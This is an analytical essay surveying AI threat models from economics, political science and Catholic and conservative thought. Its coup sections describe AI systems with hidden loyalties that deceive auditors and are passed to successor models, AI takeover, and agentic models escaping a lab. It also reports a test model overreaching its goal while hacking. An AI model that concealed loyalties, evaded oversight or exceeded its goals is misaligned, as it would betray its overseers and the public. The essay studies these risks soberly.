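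Who gets the money is a separate question. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a This Is Hell! interview about the essay, Lovely pointed out that OpenAI had promised its non-profit any returns above a hundred times the original investment, but nothing forced it to share them with the world. By April 2025, Drago and Laine were reporting that OpenAI was changing its structure to remove such limits on returns.

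### Have the jobs started to go?

The Sanders report estimates that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years. To get this figure, the staff gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a government list of 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations and asked how far machines could do each one within a decade. For each occupation, they averaged the answers, counting core tasks double, then converted the average into a percentage of jobs lost and multiplied it by the number of people employed. The estimated losses were 89 percent for fast-food workers, 64 percent for accountants and 47 percent for truck drivers.

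The report concedes that "no one knows exactly what will happen", but its method is weaker than that caveat suggests. The staff asked a chatbot what machines could do and treated the answer as what employers will do. If AI takes over much of an accountant's work, a firm might dismiss accountants, or it might give each one more clients. The corporate documents the staff collected are more convincing evidence of companies' motives. The self-driving truck company Aurora tells investors that it can cut driver costs by roughly 24 to 40 percent, and lists "no workers compensation" as an advantage.

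Studies of actual employment have reached different conclusions. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out an average effect larger than 1 percent.

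Both studies could be right. The Danish surveys covered people who already had jobs, so they were poorly suited to detecting firms that had stopped hiring graduates, which is where Drago and Laine expect the trouble to start. But American interest rates rose and a technology hiring boom ended at about the same time as chatbots arrived, and statistical controls may not remove all of those effects. Neither study covers the much more capable agents that companies sell in 2026.

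Economists also disagree about the longer run. The Sanders report cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who attribute 50 to 70 percent of the change in America's wage structure over four decades to falling relative pay among people who did routine work in fast-automating industries. They also found that between 1987 and 2016 automation removed jobs faster than new kinds of work appeared. Many other economists expect new jobs to make up for the losses, as they did for much of the twentieth century. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages fall sharply but later recover because machines still cannot do some tasks.

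People can accept the threat model without taking the labour movement's side. Matthew Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive before 2045. Yet he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work and describes the potential market on its website as "absurdly large".

### Would a coup come first?

Another reader of *The Intelligence Curse* thought the series put far too much weight on slow, weak economic effects. This reader argued that if people lose control for reasons other than misaligned AI, the cause is more likely to be a coup, propaganda or lobbying, and that each may need a different response.

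The reply was that economic pressure works faster when technology changes faster, and often has little effect for years until a crisis brings out its effects all at once. The world wars, for instance, suddenly forced governments to adapt to industrialisation. On this view, leaders who can see where things are heading may also act before competition forces them to, and coups and lobbying become easier when people have no economic role. The reply included a concession that the series covers propaganda only in passing, but also a complaint that basic discussions of alignment draw only on machine learning and one branch of moral philosophy, leaving out economics, politics and history.

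The reader answered that fast change and sudden crises help coup plotters just as much. That seems right, so the order of events matters. Somebody who controls an automated army doesn't have to wait for mass unemployment before attempting a coup. But a general strike can help defeat a coup only while the economy still needs the strikers, so protecting workers' leverage would have some value even if a coup is the greater danger.

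### Should the safety movement campaign on jobs?

In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published that spring, argued that the movement would stay this small unless it took up issues that already worry people, such as jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. In a poll it cites, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

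Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that safety arguments will never outweigh the industry's money unless organised groups of voters back them. McCoy thinks the problems people notice with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres share one cause, a few investors and executives who answer to nobody, and that people who fear extinction have been fighting the same thing from another angle. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks "side roads" are the only way to reach that issue.

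Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees. He thinks the movement's main assets are its experts' credibility and the vague support most people already give to regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could lose both. A movement with many causes might also give up its demands on extinction risk in exchange for others when legislators start to bargain. Sherman's career gives some support to the worry about credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, when recordings emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words.

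One reader of the Transformer article objected that unemployment is a problem of governance, not safety, and that losing control of an AI system isn't an extension of losing a job. Another feared that a left-wing coalition would turn AI into a partisan issue, and thought populist conservatives would also hate a future in which nobody can get ahead by working hard.

The practical demands overlap more than the first objection implies. The AFL-CIO wants companies to test AI systems before and during use, protect whistleblowers and pay for the harm their products cause. Many people who worry about extinction want the same, though the AFL-CIO's programme doesn't mention it.

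The reader who worried about partisanship offered a precedent from outside AI. When Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, tried to sell off public land, this reader thought opposition from President Trump's own supporters was crucial. This is only one case, but it suggests that a campaign against a powerful industry needn't be left-wing.

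## Coups, tyranny and state failure: threat models from political science

One sceptical reader of *The Intelligence Curse* thought people were more likely to lose control through a coup than through slow economic pressure. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how such a coup might happen. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, also worry about tyranny, and just as much about governments that become too weak to govern.

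Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the report for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working for Open Philanthropy, which also employed Carlsmith when he wrote about power-seeking AI. The three thank for their comments both Carlsmith and Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies how governments prevent coups. As with *Gradual Disempowerment*, people close to the AI safety community took their mechanism from another discipline.

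### Why rulers need soldiers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials. Soldiers may refuse to fire, officials may delay or leak an order, and workers may strike. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

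In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most support whoever they expect to win. A government that soldiers dislike can survive for years because each of them expects the others to defend it. A small faction can also overthrow a government that most soldiers prefer if it convinces them that everyone else has already changed sides, which is why plotters traditionally seize the radio station.

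New rulers then need the rest of the country to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with it. An elected leader can also carry out an "executive coup" by filling the courts and legislature with supporters and removing checks one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader has to keep the support of many allies, who need some reason to give it.

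### How AI could replace their cooperation

The most direct of Forethought's three risk factors is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. A head of state who is already commander-in-chief could insist that military robots follow the commander's orders, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order. Davidson thinks such an army would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. Governments also have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap, obedient AI civilian staff would let a leader use those powers against opponents.

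AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Such a system would appear to work for the government while serving somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, few people will be in a position to notice a hidden loyalty, and each generation could pass it on to the next. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims, but Forethought judged in 2025 that nobody could easily do this to a prominent system without colleagues finding out. Detection methods will also improve, though an outside auditor may have weaker AI than the company it audits.

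Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at political strategy, persuasion or hacking. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and perhaps as governments merge projects for security. Access could also narrow within each developer, because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and the researchers who now see those models may lose their jobs once AI can do the research. The three factors reinforce one another. For example, a leader with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into government.

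All of this requires AI that outperforms top human experts, and the first two factors also require governments and armies to depend on it. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos are already very good at hacking, but armies still consist mostly of people.

### An AI takeover with a human in charge

The argument follows the usual account of an AI takeover almost step by step.

| AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
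|---|---|
| People build AI that outperforms them | People build AI that outperforms them |
| The AI has goals of its own and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Carlsmith's first two premises, that people can build such systems and have strong incentives to, support both columns. A coup doesn't need his third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, because it could happen even if engineers solved alignment completely. A coup also needs less explanation because many generals and presidents have wanted more power, while Shah complained that nobody had said why anyone would build a utility maximiser.

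Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, about the same as his estimate for an AI takeover, and called the number "very made up". He reasoned roughly that a coup requires several steps, two of them perhaps 40 percent likely each and the others fairly likely. Those two steps together have a 16 percent chance, so the others would need a combined probability of about 60 percent for a total of 10 percent. While answering, he noticed that a coup could come from either a company or a president, and that adding the two probabilities might give a higher figure.

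### Objections to the coup model

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that a plotter couldn't trust the AI, because a system that can hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be deceiving the person it claims to serve. He added that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, so even a 5 percent chance of handing the world to a misaligned machine ought to deter them. Davidson replied that companies will probably deploy their systems widely despite the risk of misalignment, and that making a system secretly loyal may not add much to that risk. He conceded that a plotter would want to spread the AI faster than rivals spread theirs, and that fear of misalignment would discourage this.

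In online discussion of the report, another reader treated a coup as the lesser evil. If a human dictator would destroy 10 percent of the future's value and a misaligned AI all of it, anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10 percent should prefer a coup that ended the race making a takeover likely. This calculation is very longtermist, since few people living under a permanent dictator would consider it only a 10 percent loss. It also depends on the coup removing the risk of an AI takeover. But the plotters would have to rely heavily on AI because most people would oppose them, and that would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take power itself. If the AI then handed over the power it had won, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was already less likely. Even then, a misaligned system might be keeping a human figurehead for as long as one was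 useful.

Filan also worried that if AI systems had to obey the law, as Forethought proposed, nobody could break it and the world might become too stable. The United States, for example, began with an illegal rebellion. When a constitution breaks down today, soldiers and officials decide at the time whom to support. In an automated army, that choice would be built in beforehand, and Davidson agreed that no choice is neutral. He suggested that AI systems might predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, since otherwise the judges could stage a coup themselves.

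Fear of a coup may also make one more likely, because a leader who expects somebody to seize power with AI could respond by putting allies in charge of the AI companies. Forethought hopes that powerful people will support safeguards because none of them knows who would win. That is a good argument for most of them, but a much weaker one for a president or chief executive who already has a fair idea of who the winner would be.

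### The narrow corridor

In Forethought's model, the danger is that a state, or whoever captures it, has too much power. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier add the opposite danger, that a state has too little. Bullock's field is public administration, the study of how government agencies work. Hammond works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Krier works on AI policy.

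They take their main idea from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty requires a state strong enough to keep order and provide services, and a society strong enough to stop the state from abusing its strength. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state that overpowers society a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign, and a state too weak to protect anyone an "absent Leviathan". Free societies are in the corridor between the two. The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and a country stays inside it only if the two sides grow stronger together.

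New technology can upset the balance of power between state and society. Factory work made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted with social security and collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues think AI could push a country into either despotism or state failure.

AI could greatly increase state capacity, meaning a government's ability to raise revenue, enforce the law and carry out its decisions. Much of that would be welcome, but some laws are tolerable only because police enforce them loosely. For example, many drivers roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and Tesla's self-driving software could do the same until a 2022 safety recall removed the feature. A government that could watch every junction could make human drivers come to a full stop too, and it could watch its critics just as closely.

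AI might also spread faster among citizens, companies and criminals than among government departments. People could use it to create false identities and hide money in structures that no official can follow. Malicious groups could use it to manipulate elections or organise insurgencies. Even without malice, billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than a government could track.

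### A tax audit at three levels

Bullock and colleagues examine how AI might change individual decisions, the structure of agencies, and how voters influence government. They use tax audits to illustrate individual decisions, but the example also works for the other two.

The US Internal Revenue Service audits an unusually large share of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and Black single mothers are among the worst affected. This is partly because claimants' returns are simple enough for fairly crude software to audit automatically. A more capable system could ignore trivial discrepancies and analyze the complicated returns that rich people file, which would make audits fairer as well as cheaper.

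If the new system works, the agency will need fewer examiners. Scholars of public administration distinguish "street-level" agencies, where officials deal with the public and use their own judgment, from "system-level" ones, where software makes most of the decisions. If the tax agency becomes system-level, thirty people might set the audit rules for the whole country. With a single instruction, they could order audits of every donor to an opposition party, something that would once have required thousands of examiners to cooperate. Bullock and colleagues suggest that this centralisation of control may be the most important danger inside agencies.

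An agency's structure can also make good software useless. In one field study, a model identified bogus firms and inspectors confirmed that they didn't exist, but the tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

Voters and legislators are supposed to notice abuses and stop them. For voters, Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could comment on policy or even vote for them. Taxpayers with no time to read about audit rules could leave it to their twins. Bullock and colleagues say a twin that was right in 99 percent of cases might be a reasonable proxy, but that depends on which way the errors go. In a vote between two options, if the wrong 1 percent of votes all moved from one side to the other, the margin would change by two percentage points, enough to decide a close election. The company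 that supplied the twins could cause this deliberately or by accident. Bullock and colleagues also ask whether people would lose something valuable by leaving politics to a proxy, even an accurate one.

In a scenario Hammond published in 2023, AI accountants instead make everyone's finances so complicated that the tax agency can audit hardly anyone.

### Hammond's route from anarchism to the state

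That scenario comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays in which Hammond worked out much of the argument. The series starts with imaginary cheap glasses that let people see through walls and clothes. People could get used to nudity, wear lead underwear and line their walls, or have the state inspect everyone's glasses. A simple agreement not to use the glasses would fail, because each person would gain by breaking it. Hammond thinks the glasses are barely a metaphor for AI, which can already identify people by their walk and work out what somebody is typing from the sound of the keys.

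The theory behind the series comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because dealing with outsiders is expensive. A firm has to find them, bargain with them and check their work. When these transaction costs are high, it makes more sense to hire employees and supervise them. Hammond extends this to governments. A state taxes pollution, for example, because millions of people can't each negotiate with every factory. If AI makes bargaining and monitoring cheap, the most efficient size of government will change.

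AI could make governments stronger or weaker relative to the rest of society. Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. But in *AI and Leviathan* Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because companies will adopt it faster and constitutional rights limit what the state can do with it. For example, the Fifth Amendment protects defendants from having to incriminate themselves, but an employer with a hidden camera and a good AI lie detector might get the information without asking.

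Hammond uses the taxi trade as a precedent. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years as ride-sharing apps took over, and much of the power to regulate drivers passed from a public commission to private platforms. In the *AI and Leviathan* scenario, nearly everything shifts from public to private control in this way. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so people turn to private arbitration, and neighbourhoods buy their own drones. By the 2040s the United States would be a failed state if it weren't for scattered private cities, and few people venture outside them without their own security. Engineers in one of these cities then switch on a superintelligent machine, and no government is left that could stop them, so state collapse matters even to someone who cares only about extinction.

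Some of Hammond's details have proved accurate. He expected weakly agentic AI systems to leak onto the internet by 2027, and in 2026 rather stronger ones escaped from OpenAI. His assumption that alignment gets easier as models grow looks less plausible after those events.

Hammond was an anarchist as a teenager and moved to Washington for a fellowship at the Mercatus Center, which he calls the reputed home of "rationalist libertarians". He came to value the state after concluding that, without one, people would soon fall under the control of whoever built the best army. From Friedrich Hayek he takes the view that officials can never match the knowledge contained in market prices, so government should be strong but limited. These politics affect his scenario, which describes the private services that replace the state in more detail than the people who can't pay for them. A labour economist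 would probably have put those people first.

### Remedies that conflict

Bullock and colleagues want governments to adopt AI while human officials keep real oversight, and to use technology that protects privacy and create new ways for citizens to take part. Forethought wants several independent developers to supply military AI, and rules that stop any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. It also opposes merging AI development into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, because nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the whole army would depend on one supplier. Forethought admits that a single project could also slow the race between developers and make their models harder to steal.

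A central authority strong enough to prevent a state's collapse can also enable a coup. For example, a tax agency without AI will be outmatched by taxpayers' AI accountants, but a president could use an agency with excellent AI against opponents.

Hammond's scenario and Forethought's proposals conflict most over vetoes. In Hammond's scenario, America declines partly because judicial review, the Senate filibuster, procurement rules and union protests hold up reforms that other countries pass. Forethought would add such obstacles. It suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons might need approval from several people before acting, perhaps with a court able to block unlawful orders. These rules would slow a coup plotter, but similar rules in civilian agencies would also slow a government trying to keep up.

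They also differ over who should have powerful AI. Forethought would make AI that is good at strategy available to the public where possible, so that no small group has an advantage. Hammond also values open-source AI as a check on monopoly, but warns that if offensive capabilities spread faster than defences, the disorder could bring about the Leviathan that open-source enthusiasts fear. Which danger is greater depends largely on how far ahead the best developer is. A lead of several years would make a coup much easier, but if the lead were only a few weeks, a government would have many more groups to keep up with.

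A state could have powerful AI without giving anyone sole command of it. Forethought would share the most dangerous capabilities only with several trusted bodies, such as auditors and legislators from different parties. Bullock and colleagues also oppose control by a few people. Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed national project might be safer than the present arrangement, though he thought several regulated projects would be safer still. With two developers, one company's AI could operate a military robot while another's could shut it down. The state would have to set this up before a war or an emergency, because a crisis gives leaders the best excuse to remove the second company's ability to shut the robot down.

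### Seven threats to democratic institutions

Democracies can also deteriorate without a coup or a collapse. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe seven ways this could happen. Many contributors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, are computer scientists, but the draft's framework comes from the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch. In the 1960s, Easton and Deutsch described government as a loop in which citizens send demands to institutions, institutions turn them into decisions, and citizens respond to the results. Each of the seven threats weakens part of this loop.

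| Threat | What happens | Would better alignment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People rely on similar models, and public debate loses variety | Current methods help to cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Chatbots flatter users and harden their opinions | Current methods help to cause it |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions swamp agencies | No |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible claims cost much less to produce than to check | No |
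| Unauditable authority | Automated decisions are too opaque and numerous to oversee | Partly |
| Normative centralisation | Governments buy AI that has its developer's values built in | Current methods help to cause it |
| Power concentration | Institutions need people less, so citizens lose leverage | No |

The congested bureaucracy is an example of a harm in which nobody does anything wrong. When an agency asks for comments on a new rule, officials treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows something about the subject. Once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, its length and quality no longer show either. Checking identities doesn't help, because every letter may come from a real citizen with a real opinion. This is a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since no single writer could prevent it by holding back.

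Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven threats are already visible to some degree. Their best-documented case is a deliberate deception from January 2024, when robocalls with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and urged them to save their votes for November instead of voting in the primary. The case shows that faking a candidate's voice has become cheap, but it doesn't show that the calls changed the result.

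Power concentration is the broadest of the seven threat models. Researchers who map it use the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People can use one kind to gain another, as when a rich business owner funds a politician, but different people have usually held each kind. A senior FBI official, for example, is seldom rich or famous. AI could concentrate all four at once if machines replaced workers, soldiers, officials and the people who shape public opinion.

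The scheme also shows why old defences against coups may fail. Autocrats often protect themselves by setting rival armed forces against each other. Democracies rely more on legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can refuse to take part, all of which depend on a plotter needing many people to cooperate.

### Does it matter who is in charge?

Forethought's coup and Carlsmith's takeover differ mainly in whether a person or a machine gives the orders. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed that people stop sorting risks into misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems act as agents, misusing one amounts to giving it a bad instruction and leaving it to act. After the instruction is given, misuse looks much like misalignment.

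Many of the technical problems also overlap. Detecting a model that is pretending to be aligned requires similar methods to detecting a secret trigger that somebody planted. A person who tricks a model into breaking its rules and another AI that sends it a harmful message pose similar problems. Ngo therefore proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately, whoever leads it.

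Ngo thought the size of the coalition often matters more. He argued that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss such weapons as something terrorists might build with freely available AI, which is a reason to restrict it. States will have powerful AI whatever the rules on open models, so someone who fears states might want open models to help with defence.

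Ngo's proposal works better for detecting a power grab than for preventing one. A monitor can catch an AI system taking over military computers no matter who gave the order. But research that makes AI more obedient, and so less likely to pursue its own goals, may also make it more useful to an owner who wants to seize power. The word "illegitimately" is also hard to apply to an executive coup, because the leader may have a legal argument for every step.

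Ngo suspected, without polling to back it up, that Democrats worry more about small groups with dangerous technology and Republicans more about powerful central institutions. He didn't want AI safety to split the same way. Hammond, a former anarchist, doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since his longest scenario is about a government too weak to stop anyone.

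## Human dignity and moral order: Catholic and conservative accounts of AI risk

Catholic and conservative writers worry about coups, machine takeovers and collapsing wages, but they also describe harms that could occur in a rich, peaceful country where elections still work. The most detailed account is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a 117-paragraph note that Pope Francis approved in January 2025. Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. Its explanation of how AI could cause these harms comes from theology and from philosophers such as Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas.

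### What the Vatican thinks a person is

AI researchers usually define intelligence by what a system can do. A machine passes the Turing test, for instance, if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican objects that this definition covers only how well a system performs certain tasks. It holds that people think with their whole selves, including their bodies, emotions, relationships and conscience, and can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset.

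The Vatican fears that people who define intelligence by the tasks it can perform will start to value one another in the same way. Someone who could no longer do anything useful would then seem to be worth less. In Catholic teaching, dignity comes from God, who made people in his image, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person all have it in full.

According to a footnote, even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would only be performing functions. Building better models therefore can't refute or confirm the argument, and a reader who doesn't believe in God may see no reason to accept it. However, much of the threat model doesn't depend on the argument.

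### Handing over judgement, work and company

The threat model begins with what Pope Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", the belief that technology can solve every problem and that efficiency matters more than people. Organisations that hold this belief give tasks to AI whenever it is cheaper or faster, including tasks that people need to do themselves. A few large companies also control most of the widely used AI.

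The Vatican holds that only a person can be morally responsible, so a hospital that lets software choose whom to treat remains responsible for the choice, though it may have lost track of who is responsible. Because a deep neural network's answers are hard to explain and their consequences may take years to appear, the Vatican wants someone to be accountable at every stage. Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, warned specialists in public administration in August 2026 that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines", according to *Pope Leo XIV to the World’s Governments* (Hale, 2026).

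The Vatican also objects to software that scores people on their past behaviour. ProPublica's investigation of pretrial software was about racial inequality, which better data might reduce. The Vatican shares the worry about prejudice in the data, but it would object even to a perfectly accurate score, because it holds that a person's record should never rule out mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change.

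The Vatican agrees with unions that AI can deskill workers, be used to monitor them and force them to keep pace with machines. It also agrees with Drago and Laine that human labour may lose its economic value. Drago and Laine see the harm mostly as lost leverage, and think a secure share of AI's profits would repair much of it. The Vatican thinks people also grow, form friendships and share responsibility for the world through work, so an income alone would not replace a job.

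The third area is relationships. Children who treat chatbots like people may carry habits from those exchanges into their dealings with others, and see a teacher, for example, as a dispenser of information. Lonely adults may settle for a system that imitates empathy but, in the Vatican's view, cannot feel it. Some people may look to AI for the meaning they would otherwise seek in God. The Vatican calls this idolatry, and says people who worship something they made are worshipping themselves.

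These losses could also keep people from noticing them. The note quotes the French novelist Georges Bernanos, who feared the growing number of "men accustomed from their childhood to desire only what machines can give". Once people want nothing else, nobody complains, and companies have no reason to offer anything different. The Vatican is describing a loop in people's own desires, similar to the one *Gradual Disempowerment* describes in economies and governments.

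The account is weaker on AI systems themselves. It assumes that they ultimately pursue goals people have given them, although it accepts that people may have less control as the systems learn more independently. This assumption fits the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, where the testers set a harmless goal and the model went too far in pursuing it. It doesn't fit a system with a lasting hidden goal of its own, the case that most worries people who fear agentic misalignment.

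### From weapons to human survival

In its note on AI, the Vatican argues that soldiers who attack by remote control see less of the devastation and feel less responsible for it. It also argues that autonomous weapons weaken the rule that war must be a last resort by making war easier to wage, and that they may set off an arms race. The note repeats Pope Francis's demand that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

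The note treats extinction as an extension of the problem of autonomous weapons. It argues that machines able to kill precisely without a human are a small step from machines able to destroy on a large scale, so researchers' fears for humanity's survival deserve serious attention. But it calls misuse by malicious people "more immediate and pressing", citing past atrocities.

In May 2026 Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal papal letter on Church teaching), which is about AI. The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that conversations with industry leaders had shaped his position. Some were "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons that people could no longer effectively govern. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), on the US bishops' website (USCCB),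 reports that Church leaders had been meeting Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade and that Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the launch.

By September, Leo was talking directly about extinction. President Trump had just told the United Nations that fears about AI's danger to humanity were a "hoax". On a flight back from France, Leo told reporters that experts' concerns were not "fake news" and called for work to ensure that AI "does not get to a point where it could destroy humanity" (The Straits Times, *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'*, 2026). Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* reports that he also said he wasn't in panic mode and slept at night, and that the encyclical called for robust regulation and a slowdown.

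Pope Leo gave the experts' warnings as the reason for his concern, so it is not independent evidence that extinction is likely. It gives readers who already know what AI researchers think little reason to raise their estimates. His statements matter more for the audience they reach and the moral argument they add.

### Family, faith and the "race to replace"

The family is central to that moral argument. In August 2026, Leo XIV told Catholic legislators that people first learn "trust before calculation, generosity before competition" at home (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). He said AI could damage family life by reducing relationships to data and simulations, by flooding young people with content that "distorts desire", and through an economy in which families can't count on a living. The last concern connects the family to the labour tradition,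 since a couple who expect to lose their jobs may put off having children.

American conservatives have similar fears. Some helped to launch the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans that January. Progressive groups and unions also backed it, so it is a compromise, but it includes many conservative themes. It warns of a "race to replace" in which AI replaces people first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs and decisions, leaving power with "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The declaration counts childhood, family, faith and community among the things at risk, along with national security and democratic government.

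Kulveit and colleagues begin with firms that replace workers. The declaration's version doesn't require mass unemployment and can begin at home, when a child confides in a chatbot instead of a parent. The declaration also blames particular people, "an influential fringe" who want to alter or replace humanity.

The Vatican makes a related criticism of transhumanists, who in its view treat the body as an obstacle. Gebru and Torres attack the same movement because of its links to eugenics, so critics on the religious right and the academic left both object to transhumanism, but for different reasons. Brennan's reply to Torres applies here too, since many people who build or fear advanced AI have no interest in transhumanism.

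*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) includes religious objections to superintelligence from evangelical leaders. Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary", and Walter Kim warned against building "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Both wanted AI that helps people. The same source includes a statement from Mark Beall, who described superintelligence without safeguards as "power without moral restraint".

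Many of these writers also refuse to treat AI systems as persons. According to the Future of Life Institute, the declaration's principles rule out AI personhood and require labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, which opens with a verse from the Letter of James, denies that intelligence gives machines the same moral worth as humans, "much less divine-like status". This view conflicts with Salib's proposal to let capable AI systems own property and make contracts. Someone who thinks only people can bear responsibility would object that such a law gives rights to something that can't have duties.

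### Growth and China first

Others on the American right think slowing down is the greater danger. Winfield notes that Trump has often warned that the United States must stay ahead of China. When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, many people in the technology industry and the US government replied that such worries were unwarranted and would hurt innovation and growth, according to The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). The article also described growing unease among populists while people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the administration.

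The China-first position rests on a threat model of its own. The United States restricts its companies, China doesn't restrict its own, and China gains the stronger economy and army. Americans then lose some of their freedom to govern themselves. A populist who distrusts technology companies is also defending self-government, but against executives nobody elected. (Hammond fears something different again, a state too weak to govern at all.)

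Competition with China is a good reason for one country not to stop alone, but the winner of the race might still be unable to control what it had built. The competition also has little bearing on the harms to children and families, because a law against selling companion chatbots to twelve-year-olds would hardly affect America's position in a contest over military AI.

### What a death toll would miss

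Suppose that a hospital can't treat everyone, and that 60 in every 100 patients live when doctors choose whom to treat, but 63 live when software chooses. The Vatican's note insists that people must always make decisions about treatment, which on these invented figures could mean three more deaths per 100 patients. The best defence of this rule is that doctors can take the software's advice and still decide, and might then save all 63. But if they accept every recommendation without thinking, they are responsible in name only. The rule may therefore lead to more deaths, and the note doesn't discuss how many would be too many.

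Most of the harms in these accounts would not change the number of deaths or people's incomes. The last column of this table gives possible ways to measure them.

| Harm | Example | What someone could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | A patient can't find out why the hospital refused treatment | Whether a named person can explain and reverse the decision |
| Weaker relationships | A teenager confides only in a chatbot | Time with friends and family, before and after |
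| Work without judgement | A nurse on full pay follows a screen all day | Skills, and control over the work |
| Misplaced worship | Someone asks AI for the meaning of life and stops praying | Very little |

One objection is that people in a plural society don't agree on what dignity is. The Vatican holds that the unborn have dignity, which many people who care about human dignity would reject. Leo asked legislators to strengthen "marriage and families", and voters disagree about what that requires. A regulator enforcing a law against harming the family would need a narrower definition, and some people would object to any definition chosen.

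One reply is that a death toll also involves moral choices. Someone has to decide whether to count people not yet born, and Carlsmith's total leaves out disasters from which humanity recovers. The Vatican also warns of "digital reductionism", in which people set aside whatever they can't compute and eventually forget it. This is a fair warning against treating an unmeasured harm as zero, but it doesn't help us judge whether the harm is large.

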